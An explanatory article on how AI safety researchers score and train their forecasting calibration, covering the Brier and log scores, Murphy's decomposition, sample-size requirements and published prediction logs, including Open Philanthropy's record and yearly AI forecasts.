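# How AI safety researchers measure and train their own calibration

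## What calibration is and how it is scored

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, often have to act on claims they cannot be sure of. Many of them put numbers on their uncertainty. They might give a 70% chance that a training method will hold up under a harder test, or a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The first claim will turn out true or false within weeks, but researchers may get no feedback on the second during their careers. Many of the field's central claims are like the second because they concern systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers who are overconfident about such a claim can stay that way for years because nothing happens to correct them.

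Long-range forecasts in other fields suggest how large calibration errors can become. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios, of which 15% came about. Pessimists gave a probability of 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% came about. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the mathematics of forecasting, quotes these figures. They describe pundits, not AI researchers, most of whose long-range claims cannot be checked yet.

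One response is to practise on questions that resolve soon. A question resolves when a stated rule settles it as true or false on a stated date. People disagree about whether skill on these questions carries over to questions that take longer to resolve, but that skill can be measured, and most of the tools for measuring it come from weather forecasting.

### Credence, calibration and discrimination

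A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and calibration is the match between stated credences and how often the claims given those credences turn out true. No single outcome can refute a credence strictly between 0 and 100%. If a forecaster gives rain a 25% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. Errors show up only across many forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid, quoted by Foster and Vohra, proposed looking for them by taking all the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value, plotting the proportion of those days on which it rained against the forecast, and repeating this for every other value. If the points fall on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated.

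Discrimination is the ability to give higher credences to things that happen than to things that do not. Statisticians usually call it "resolution". To see how it differs from calibration, suppose a researcher makes 20 forecasts on questions that will be settled within a few months, such as whether a colleague's result will replicate, and uses only four credences.

| Stated credence | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
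|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The calibration looks imperfect, since no row's observed frequency equals its credence and the 60% row is off by 20 points. The discrimination is respectable, with claims at 90% coming true four times as often as claims at 10%. However, claims at 30% came true no more often than claims at 10%.

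In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, printed a table of this sort for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that the forecasts had some relation to the weather but that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

### The Brier score and the log score

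A single number is handier than a table for comparing two people, or one person in two different years. The difficulty is finding a score that forecasters cannot improve by saying something other than what they think. Brier complained that forecasters were tempted to game the older scoring systems, because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather.

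His solution was to square the errors. The modern Brier score is the average of (credence minus outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the invented record, the four 90% forecasts that came true each have a squared error of 0.01 and the one that failed has a squared error of 0.81, for a sum of 0.85. The 10% and 30% rows also sum to 0.85 each, and the 60% row sums to 1.40. The total is 3.95, and dividing by the 20 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.1975.

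To see why honesty pays, take a person whose real credence is q and who states p. By their own lights they expect a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the stated probability. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only stating the real credence gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they state 70%, 0.25 if they state 90% and 0.30 if they state 100%. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he writes only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up.

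Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between credence and outcome, without the squaring, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so they would score better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if only the honest forecast has the best expected score. They prove that the Brier score is strictly proper and that a linear score for continuous quantities, despite its intuitive appeal, is not.

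The other strictly proper rule in common use is the log score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to what happened. If a claim at 90% comes true, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.105; if it fails, the penalty is −ln 0.1, about 2.303. A person with real credence q who states p expects a penalty of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero again gives p = q. The invented record has an average log score of 0.592, against 0.693 for someone who always answers 50%.

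The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1. The Brier penalty for a failed forecast is 0.980 at 99% and 0.998 at 99.9%, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 2% of the time, their expected Brier score is less than 2% worse than if they had said 2%, but their expected log score is about 42% worse. The log score is therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to distinguish small risks from very small ones, but a single failed forecast at 100% makes the average score infinite.

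Scoring conventions differ, so published scores need to be compared with care. Brier's formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. The 0.19 he reports for ten rain forecasts would be 0.095 today. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign so that higher scores are better, but most later work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

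### Splitting the Brier score

A score of 0.1975 does not by itself tell the researcher what to work on. They might have poor calibration or poor discrimination, or they might have picked hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three terms, one for each of these possibilities:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term.

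The calibration term is the squared gap between credence and observed frequency in each row, averaged over all the forecasts. The gaps in the invented record are 10, 10, 20 and 10 points and the rows are of equal size, so the term is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0175. The discrimination term is calculated the same way from the gap between each row's observed frequency and the overall base rate of 40%, which gives (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.16)/4 = 0.06. The base-rate term is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and depends only on the questions. Together, the terms give 0.0175 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.1975.

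The statistician Stefan Siegert gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, and it also makes the terms easier to understand. We score the same 20 questions three times: first with the stated credences, then with each credence replaced by the frequency observed in its row, and finally with the base rate for every question. The calibration term is the improvement from the first score to the second. The discrimination term is the difference between the third score and the second, and the base-rate term is the third score.

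| Forecaster | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Base-rate term | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, as stated | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.1975 | 0.592 |
| Researcher, credences replaced by observed frequencies | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.544 |
| Always 40% (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Always 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Replacing the credences removes the whole calibration error and leaves discrimination unchanged. In general, a person can repair poor calibration with arithmetic, by noticing that the events they gave 60% happened 40% of the time and saying 40% from then on, but better discrimination requires knowing more about the subject. Foster and Hart (2023) used this idea to build a procedure that replaces each of another forecaster's predictions, as it comes in, with the average outcome so far on the occasions when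 that forecaster made the same prediction. In the long run, the procedure does at least as well as the original forecaster would have done with perfect calibration.

In real records, unlike the invented one, people give credences such as 83%, 85% and 88%, and each exact value may occur only once. Researchers therefore usually group nearby credences, but groups that are too wide or too narrow give misleading results. Suppose the researcher had merged the two lower rows into one group and the two upper rows into another. The lower group would have an average credence of 20% and an observed frequency of 20%, which looks like perfect calibration only because the errors at 10% and 30% cancel. Murphy's three terms, computed from the group averages, would come to 0.21125 instead of the true 0.1975. Siegert attributes the mismatch to the averaging, which makes the terms describe a different set of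 forecasts from the one the person made. Computing the terms as differences between scores, as in his derivation, makes the sum exact again. At the other extreme, if every forecast has its own group, each observed frequency is 0% or 100%, and the "corrected" forecasts appear to predict every outcome with certainty.

The base-rate term also means that Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. Someone who logs only questions where the event happens 5% of the time, and answers 5% to all of them, scores 0.0475, far better than the researcher's 0.1975, with no discrimination at all. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same questions. A common fix is the skill score, the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than a reference forecaster's. Relative to always forecasting the base rate, the researcher's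 skill score is (0.24 − 0.1975)/0.24, or about 18%.

Much then depends on the choice of reference forecast. Siegert warns that the historical average is often a poor reference when the quantity follows a trend. He scored forecasts of European summer temperatures with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities, and their average penalty was 0.138 degrees. Using the historical record as the forecast gave a penalty of 0.22, and a simple rule based on the previous year's temperature gave 0.18. About half of the forecasts' apparent advantage disappeared when they were compared with the simple rule instead of the historical record. It is easy to make the same mistake with forecasts of AI progress, since a person can beat the average of past years just by noticing that the numbers go up.

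### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster in the third row of the table above, who says 40% every time, has a perfect calibration term despite knowing only the overall frequency. Gneiting and Raftery observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated the probabilities are on particular outcomes. The researcher is less well calibrated than this forecaster but has a better Brier score.

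Foster and Hart give a starker case. It rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% in turn and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Vohra add a third, who alternates between 90% and 10%. This forecaster is miscalibrated, since it always rains after a "90%", and yet is plainly more use than the one who says 50%. (The Brier score agrees, at 0.01.)

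Checking calibration on parts of the record as well as on the whole can expose a forecaster who is calibrated overall but uninformative, provided someone thinks of the right way to divide the record. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. A researcher can run the same kind of check by separating, for instance, forecasts about their own experiments from forecasts about other people's.

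Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule without any randomness, the opponent can keep the forecasts miscalibrated. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives a simple strategy for this, in which the opponent makes it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and wet whenever it is less. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points from the frequency that follows it. If the forecaster may choose each day's forecast partly by chance, and the opponent has to choose the weather without seeing the draw, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies over a long enough run, whatever the weather.

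The proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey is short. The forecaster chooses from a grid of probabilities, say 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error at the end. If the opponent has to announce a strategy in advance, including any randomness in it, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest point on the grid. Over many days the calibration error will be small, because the only systematic error comes from the rounding. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might announce. By the minimax theorem, the order of announcement does not matter in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both sides may randomise. So a single randomised forecasting method must keep the error small against every possible sequence of weather, and a person could follow it with no meteorological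 knowledge.

Researchers presumably don't forecast this way, but the theorem shows that a good calibration record on its own proves very little about understanding. A more sophisticated test doesn't easily solve the problem. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after finitely many forecasts and would pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test by using a suitable randomised method. Foster and Vohra also describe some ways around this. Some quick tests can be beaten only by a forecaster with implausible computing power. Comparing forecasters can also help, because when one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify that expert. In practice, this favours scoring several people on the same questions over relying on one person's calibration curve alone.

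Calibration is still worth having, and the best argument for it concerns decisions. Suppose someone always picks the action that would be best if their forecast were right. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the person's calibration error, measured by what is at stake in the decision, equals their regret, which is how much better they would have done by choosing one different action for all the occasions on which they had a given credence. If their credences are calibrated, this regret goes to zero in the long run for every decision problem with bounded stakes. For example, a safety team that delays a release whenever its credence in a serious flaw exceeds 20% needs about 20% of the releases it assigns that credence to have such a flaw. The guarantee doesn't cover what the team could have gained by telling flawed releases from sound ones (discrimination), nor does it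 apply to the log score, whose penalties have no upper limit.

### How many forecasts a self-check needs

The invented researcher's 20 forecasts contain no evidence of miscalibration. One miss in five forecasts at 90% is not enough reason to become less confident, because a perfectly calibrated person who makes five independent forecasts at 90% has a 41% chance of at least one miss. Chance alone also pushes the calibration term above zero. For a perfectly calibrated person with five forecasts at each of these four credences, the term averages 0.0315, which is higher than the researcher's 0.0175. The correction in the second row of the scoring table would therefore mostly have been a correction for luck.

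How large a record is enough depends on the size of the error one wants to catch. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives a formula that engineers use to check the share of defective parts on a production line, and it applies equally to forecasts. Let p₀ be the stated credence and p₁ the true hit rate that one wants to be able to tell apart from it. The number of forecasts at that credence must be at least

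N = [ ( z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

The two z values come from the normal distribution and set the error rates. With z₁ = 1.96, a calibrated person has a 5% chance of being wrongly judged miscalibrated. With z₂ = 0.84, a person whose true rate is p₁ has an 80% chance of being correctly judged miscalibrated. For a stated 90% and a true 80%, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.925. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 85. Because hits come in whole numbers, NIST recommends a correction, which adds another 10.

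Only forecasts made at 90% count towards the 85, so the researcher in the example, who uses 90% a quarter of the time, would need about 340 forecasts in all. Larger errors take far fewer forecasts to detect. If only 60% of the researcher's 90% forecasts came true in the long run, about a dozen of them would probably be enough to reveal the error, though the normal approximation behind the formula is rough for so few.

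The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and a researcher's forecasts often are not. Ten predictions about one new model's results on ten similar tests may all be wrong just because the model was better than expected. A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the required number of forecasts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forecasts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the requirement rises from 85 forecasts to more than 250. Spreading forecasts over unrelated subjects therefore helps more than adding questions on the same subject.

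Calibration is even harder to check for small probabilities. With the same tolerance for error, the formula requires 979 forecasts, or about 1,080 with the correction, to tell whether events forecast at 1% happen 2% of the time. It requires so many because almost all the evidence comes from the rare events. In 979 forecasts, a calibrated person would see about ten of them, and a person who understates the risk by half would see about twenty. Someone who made one independent 1% forecast every working day would need roughly four years to learn which they were.

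## Prediction logs: keeping and scoring a personal record

Researchers who want to measure their calibration have to write their forecasts down, because few people can remember several hundred of them. A prediction log is a dated record of a person's credences and how the questions resolved. It can be a spreadsheet with one row per forecast, or it can be kept on one of several websites that provide reminders and a graph. In *Track your calibration*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) recommended one of these websites, PredictionBook, to readers of the forum LessWrong. He warned that people would find it difficult to come up with good short-term predictions and to keep going despite results that would probably discourage them.

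### One entry from start to finish

Suppose a safety researcher is using a new method to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and on Monday thinks that it will probably work. Nobody could settle that belief as true or false. "This training run will beat the baseline by Friday" is better, but it leaves open which test counts, how large the improvement has to be and what happens if the run crashes. Two people would probably settle the following version the same way:

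> By 6 p.m. on Friday 16 October, the new method's refusal rate on harmful requests in the test set, averaged over three training runs, will be at least 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's. If the runs have not finished by then, this prediction counts as false.

The last sentence affects the credence. If the researcher gives a 90% chance to the runs finishing on time, and a 75% chance to a large enough improvement if they do, the credence in a yes is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. They would learn more by logging the two parts as separate questions, because they can't tell from a single "no" whether they misjudged the schedule or the method. The second question would be conditional, and they would have to void it if the runs did not finish on time.

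The runs finish on Thursday with improvements of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.8 points. The average is 2.1, so the answer is yes. The researcher may feel uneasy, since one run barely improved on the baseline. But they wrote the rule to stop themselves from deciding afterwards what "working" meant. They record a yes, with a Brier penalty of (0.68 − 1)², or about 0.10. If the answer had been no, the penalty would have been about 0.46.

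The last step is to look at the calibration curve. Suppose the log now holds 13 forecasts between 60% and 70%, with an average credence of 66%, and eight of them (62%) came true. A four-point gap in 13 forecasts could easily be luck, so the researcher has no reason to change anything yet.

Finding questions is easier for people who start from something they have already written. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that funds AI safety research among other causes, asks staff to scan their grant proposals for expectations or worries that they could turn into predictions. Staff enter these in a table with columns for credence, prediction, date, score and comments. Open Philanthropy asks them to give a calendar date if possible, rather than a phrase such as "in one year". A sample row in Javier Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), gives an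 80% chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022.

The same method works on other people's claims. The AI company Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, a safety researcher wrote a definition precise enough to judge the prediction true or false, then gave it about a 6% chance. The researcher gave the company some credit for predicting anything at all, but wished it had also predicted the steps along the way, which could have been checked sooner.

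### The tools and their users

PredictionBook users enter a statement, a credence and a date. The site notifies them when the date arrives and draws a calibration graph. Entries can be public or private. Fatebook, which the charity Sage launched in 2023, is in many ways PredictionBook's successor and can import its records. The user types a question, and Fatebook fills in the date if the question includes a phrase such as "by next month". It later emails the user a reminder to resolve the question as yes, no or ambiguous. Entries are private unless the user shares them.

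Fatebook also has a browser extension and a Slack version. The extension lets people put forecasts in a Google document, next to the research plan they concern. In Slack, one person asks a question, everyone in the channel can answer it, and each person who answers gets a Brier score when the question resolves. A setting hides colleagues' answers so that the first answer doesn't influence the others. Users can also tag their questions and see a separate track record for each tag, which helps someone check whether they are worse at predicting their own experiments than other people's.

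A spreadsheet has no reminders, and its owner has to build the calibration graph, but it can hold any extra column the owner wants. On a public forecasting site such as Metaculus, other people write most of the questions and many people answer the same ones, so forecasters can compare their scores with other people's as well as check their own calibration. But a public site will seldom have a question about whether a particular training run will beat its baseline.

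There is only scattered evidence about who uses these tools. Sage thanked early testers of the Slack version at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, the student group EA Cambridge and the forecasting team Samotsvety. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also reported installing it. The example closest to day-to-day safety research comes from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A member of one MATS team said in 2023 that he had added Fatebook to the team's Slack. The team had used PredictionBook for an earlier round of predictions about interpretability results (findings about what goes on inside a model), and he said their write-up had still not appeared because PredictionBook was clunky. No published survey seems to have measured how many safety researchers keep a log, and these cases don't show how common the habit is.

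### What long records contain

One of the longest published logs belongs to Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. In *Calibration of a thousand predictions*, she describes entering predictions in a spreadsheet over four years until a thousand had resolved. Most were about daily life, such as whether a payment would arrive by 27 January (85%) or whether lunch would include fish. She excluded 370 that she had marked as being about her own behaviour and sorted the other 630 into eleven groups by credence. On average, the observed frequency in a group was within 3 percentage points of her credence. In the group near 70%, her credences implied that 54.88 of 80 events would happen, and 55 did.

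She was surprised, because she had felt she was making the numbers up. Some of the accuracy must have been luck, because even a perfectly calibrated person making 80 independent forecasts near 70% would miss by about 4 points on average, and she missed by 0.15. Still, the record is strong evidence that quick guesses can be well calibrated on familiar, everyday questions. It contains very little about research, though, and she had thought about calibration for years.

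Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a review in 2022 of more than two years of his forecasts on public sites. Unlike Grace's log, his record consists mostly of questions that other people wrote. He had reached ninth place overall on Metaculus by answering nearly every question for about a year. The site divides yes-or-no forecasts into 20 groups and draws a 50% interval for each. His credences fell inside about 11 of the 20 intervals, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about ten. He did worse when the answer was a number or a date. Too many outcomes landed in the extreme 5% of his distributions, which means he had given extreme outcomes too little probability.

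On Good Judgment Open, another public site, Lifland's Brier score across 139 questions was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters. Both figures use Brier's original scale, so they need halving for comparison with modern scores. Lifland warned that the gap overstated his skill, since he had sometimes picked questions because he had heard that the crowd was badly wrong.

Lifland's record on AI was weaker than his record overall. He came 70th of 146 in a 2022 tournament on AI progress, after he and the crowd badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematical problem-solving and general knowledge. He was 15th in an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, according to Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.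 Lifland felt that this tournament mostly tested skill at extending trend lines.

The MATH result also led him to move his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so the revision was in the right direction but much too small. He moved his median date for transformative AI too, from about 2060 to about 2050, though he called his method for deriving such dates from benchmark results very brittle.

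Both logs belong to unusually keen forecasters. Open Philanthropy's record is more typical of people who forecast as a small part of another job. In early 2016, its staff began attaching probabilities to their expectations about grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, across fields from farm animal welfare to AI. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the 743 that staff had marked true or false.

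| Stated credence | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| All | 743 | 382 | 51% |

Each row includes its upper bound, so a forecast of exactly 70% belongs to the 60–70% row. Most rows are close to calibrated. The exception is the last one, and Prieto advised the typical staff member to be less confident about things that feel almost certain. That row has only eight forecasts, but a calibrated person with credences above 90% would get three or more of them wrong less than 4% of the time. However, anyone who inspects ten rows has a fair chance of finding one that looks bad, and Prieto stressed that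 he had formed all his hypotheses after seeing the data.

The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 staff would have got by answering 50% to everything. The weakness was in discrimination, a term Prieto put at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration term of only about 0.004. Half of the forecasts had credences between 40% and 70%. Prieto reported a likely explanation from his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who thought that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas discrimination takes research. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

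### Yearly AI forecasts that their authors graded

Several people who work on AI safety publish forecasts about AI each year and later report how they did. Most of these records measure how far off a forecast was and in which direction, but do not score any probabilities.

In December 2024, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra registered a set of predictions through a survey that Sage ran. Five questions were about AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025, and the others were about risk levels, company revenue and public concern. In her review a year later, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. The review compares her central estimates with the outcomes. She had also given probabilities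 for the four questions about risk levels, but said only that she had done fine on them.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that she came third of 421 participants, most of them fairly junior people with some experience in AI. The median participant also missed badly on revenue, forecasting $16 billion, but was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too low on two others. One person's misses are therefore a poor guide to how safety researchers in general go wrong.

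Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to score. She listed five tasks that AI systems would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that they probably would not, with about 80% confidence in each. She also gave a median and 20th and 80th percentiles for four measurable quantities. If she is well calibrated, outcomes should fall between those two percentiles about 60% of the time. Finally, she assigned probabilities to more extreme outcomes, from 10% for near-full automation of AI research to 0.5% for an irrecoverable loss of control over AI.

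One of the four quantities was the best model's "time horizon" as measured by METR, meaning how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written ten months before the forecast was due, she called the forecast much too conservative. A new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, and the new model's estimate already had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The question may therefore have no clear answer in December, although it looked easy to resolve in January.

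*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses a different scale, comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the predicted pace. In it, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo grade their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025 and describes AI progress month by month up to superhuman systems. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

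The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer the lower figure because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of progress than measures of ability are. That reason is sensible, but publishing the weights with the original forecasts would have settled the method in advance. They judged the scenario's non-numerical claims in prose, with verdicts such as "seems correct". None of this tests calibration, because the predictions they graded had no probabilities attached.

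In her yearly round-up, *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor mostly grades other people's forecasts, with verdicts such as "false" or "partially correct". Most of the forecasts she examined had overestimated AI, but she points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Her own guess, that language models would still fail at a kind of word puzzle, underestimated AI. Almost none of the forecasts due in 2025 included a probability. One exception gave a 60% chance that a certain series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, so the Brier penalty would be 0.36.

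### How a log can mislead

The simplest way to get a flattering record is to fill it with easy questions, and anything that rewards quantity adds to the temptation. The habit-tracking service Beeminder can count a user's Fatebook predictions towards a goal. According to Beeminder's *Fatebook* help page, a question with four options at 25% each counts as four predictions. Exactly one of the four will come true whatever the user knows, so the user's 25% row will look perfectly calibrated. The same temptation may explain why Brier scores on PredictionBook get better as forecasts reach further ahead, a pattern Prieto noticed. Accuracy fell with distance in data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by the US agency IARPA. Prieto's working hypothesis is that people who choose their own questions pick only the easy ones when the date is far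 off. He suspects something similar explains why Open Philanthropy's longer-range forecasts were no less accurate than its short-range ones.

Researchers can avoid favoring easy questions by giving up the choice of what to forecast, for example by making a forecast for every experiment they start or by having a colleague write the questions. A skill score, which compares their forecasts with a forecast of the base rate, also helps because easy questions improve the base rate's score too.

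A reader of Grace's post described a subtler version. Someone who learns that only 60% of their 80% forecasts come true could start putting near-certain events in the 80% row until it averaged 80%. The later underconfidence would then hide the earlier overconfidence. Plotting each year separately would reveal this, and the Brier score penalises it as it does any dishonest credence.

Unresolved questions can distort a score more than one might expect. Of the 1,345 Open Philanthropy predictions that had come due, staff had marked only 55% true or false. Another 115 were labeled "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, or a condition had not been met. The remaining 487 were overdue, mostly because staff score a grant's predictions when they consider renewing it, so they are not a random sample. If their average Brier penalty were 0.30, the combined score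 would be no better than answering 50% to every question. Reminders help with forgetfulness, and a default in the resolution rule ("if the runs have not finished, the answer is no") helps with awkward cases. The number of questions still unresolved should appear next to the score.

People may also grade their own predictions too leniently. The futurist Ray Kurzweil assessed the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 102 out of 108 as correct, or 127 out of 147 by another count. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside assessors put his accuracy below 50%. Kurzweil is not a safety researcher and gave no probabilities, but people who keep prediction logs usually grade themselves too. At Open Philanthropy, the person who wrote a prediction normally scored it, because only they were in touch with the grantee. Prieto acknowledged that they might unknowingly read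 ambiguous outcomes in their own favour.

The Kurzweil exercise is a good model for an outside check. A companion post with the same main title, *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains that the organiser split the book's predictions into 172 statements and gave every volunteer the list in a different random order. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. A researcher could do this on a small scale by asking a colleague to settle 20 randomly chosen log entries without seeing the credences. If the colleague often disagrees with the recorded answers, the resolution rules need revising. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the outside assessors found slightly more than a tenth of Kurzweil's predictions impossible to decide.

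Forecasts about one's own actions differ from other forecasts because the forecaster can change the outcome. When Grace added her 370 forecasts about her own behaviour to the other 630, her average miss rose from 2.95 to 6.25 points. She was broadly overconfident about what she would get done, and things she gave a 40% chance of doing hardly ever happened. One possible mechanism she suggested is that someone who likes being right has a small reason not to do something they gave less than a 50% chance. They should then lower the number, which gives them a larger reason not to do it. She doubted that this explained her results, since her lowest credences were fairly accurate. One Fatebook user uses the same incentive to motivate himself. He gives a high probability to finishing a task that day, then usually finishes it to protect his score. This may help productivity, but it makes the forecast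 useless as a test of calibration.

Researchers can often partly influence the outcomes they forecast. The researcher who gave the new method a 68% chance could start a fourth run on Thursday night, or keep adjusting the settings until the average passed 2 points. The resolution rule should therefore fix the number of runs and the settings in advance. Forecasts about finishing work can go under a separate tag.

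Most logs are too short to teach their owners what they want to learn. Distinguishing a 90% hit rate from an 80% one takes about 85 forecasts at the same confidence level, and Open Philanthropy had eight in its top row after six years. Pooling rows makes better use of a small record. Prieto merged all the forecasts into two groups, below and above 50%, to check for general overconfidence. Both groups deviated in the direction of overconfidence, but the 90% intervals still included perfect calibration. Cotra's ten 80% forecasts for 2026 are too few to tell much about her calibration on their own, but they would be more informative if she made a similar list every year.

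### The cost, and the questions that stay out

Each entry takes little time. Grace made her thousand predictions over four years, about five a week, and most were quick intuitions. If writing and resolving an entry takes two minutes, 250 entries a year take a little over eight hours. Careful questions with a proper resolution rule take longer, and research to improve discrimination would take longer still. Prieto was unsure whether the extra effort would be worthwhile for grant-makers, since calibration alone is useful for decisions and takes much less effort.

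Lack of motivation may be the bigger obstacle, as Yudkowsky expected. One user, asked about the benefits in the forum thread *Do you use Fatebook?*, called the results so far "meh". The case for logging is also partly unproven, because none of these records has a comparison group. Grace and Lifland were well calibrated, but nobody knows how well calibrated they would have been without their logs.

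A more serious objection is that people log what is easy to score. Benchmarks, hiring and revenue come with published numbers and dates, but the questions that matter most to safety researchers often have neither. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. In the Sage survey, how skilled the forecasters appeared seemed to depend on the choice of questions. The median participant was close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Epoch AI suggests that participants had less good data to extrapolate from when they predicted real-world effects. Someone who had logged only benchmark predictions would have been too confident in their grasp of AI's wider effects.

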